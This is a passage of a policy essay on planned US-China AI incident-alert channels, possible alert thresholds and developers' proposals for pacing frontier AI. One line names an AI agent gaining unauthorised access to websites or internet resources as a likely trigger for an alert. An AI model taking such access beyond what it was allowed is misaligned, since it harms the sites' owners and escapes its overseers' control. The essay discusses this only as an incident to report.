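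A week after Bessent's speech, it was still unclear which incidents would require an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen after one (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

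Triolo's version would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but Chan's might not if the harm was too small. Under either version, a government could stay silent about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, as long as nobody had used it for that.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. These steps mainly concern the pace of development, not a capability at which to stop. Amodei's later proposal for a legal waiting period would depend on whether a model advances the frontier,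 which is a comparison with other models. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is closer to a capability trigger because it uses capability thresholds, but neither company can make commitments on a government's behalf.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A duty to notify would be a much smaller request than a pause. Each government could promise to tell the other, through the incident channel they have already agreed to create, when its testers cannot rule out that a model has reached an agreed threshold. The United States, as the leader, would give up little, because American companies already announce many such findings. Both governments would also get some practice in declaring that a model has crossed a threshold before such a declaration required either of them to stop.
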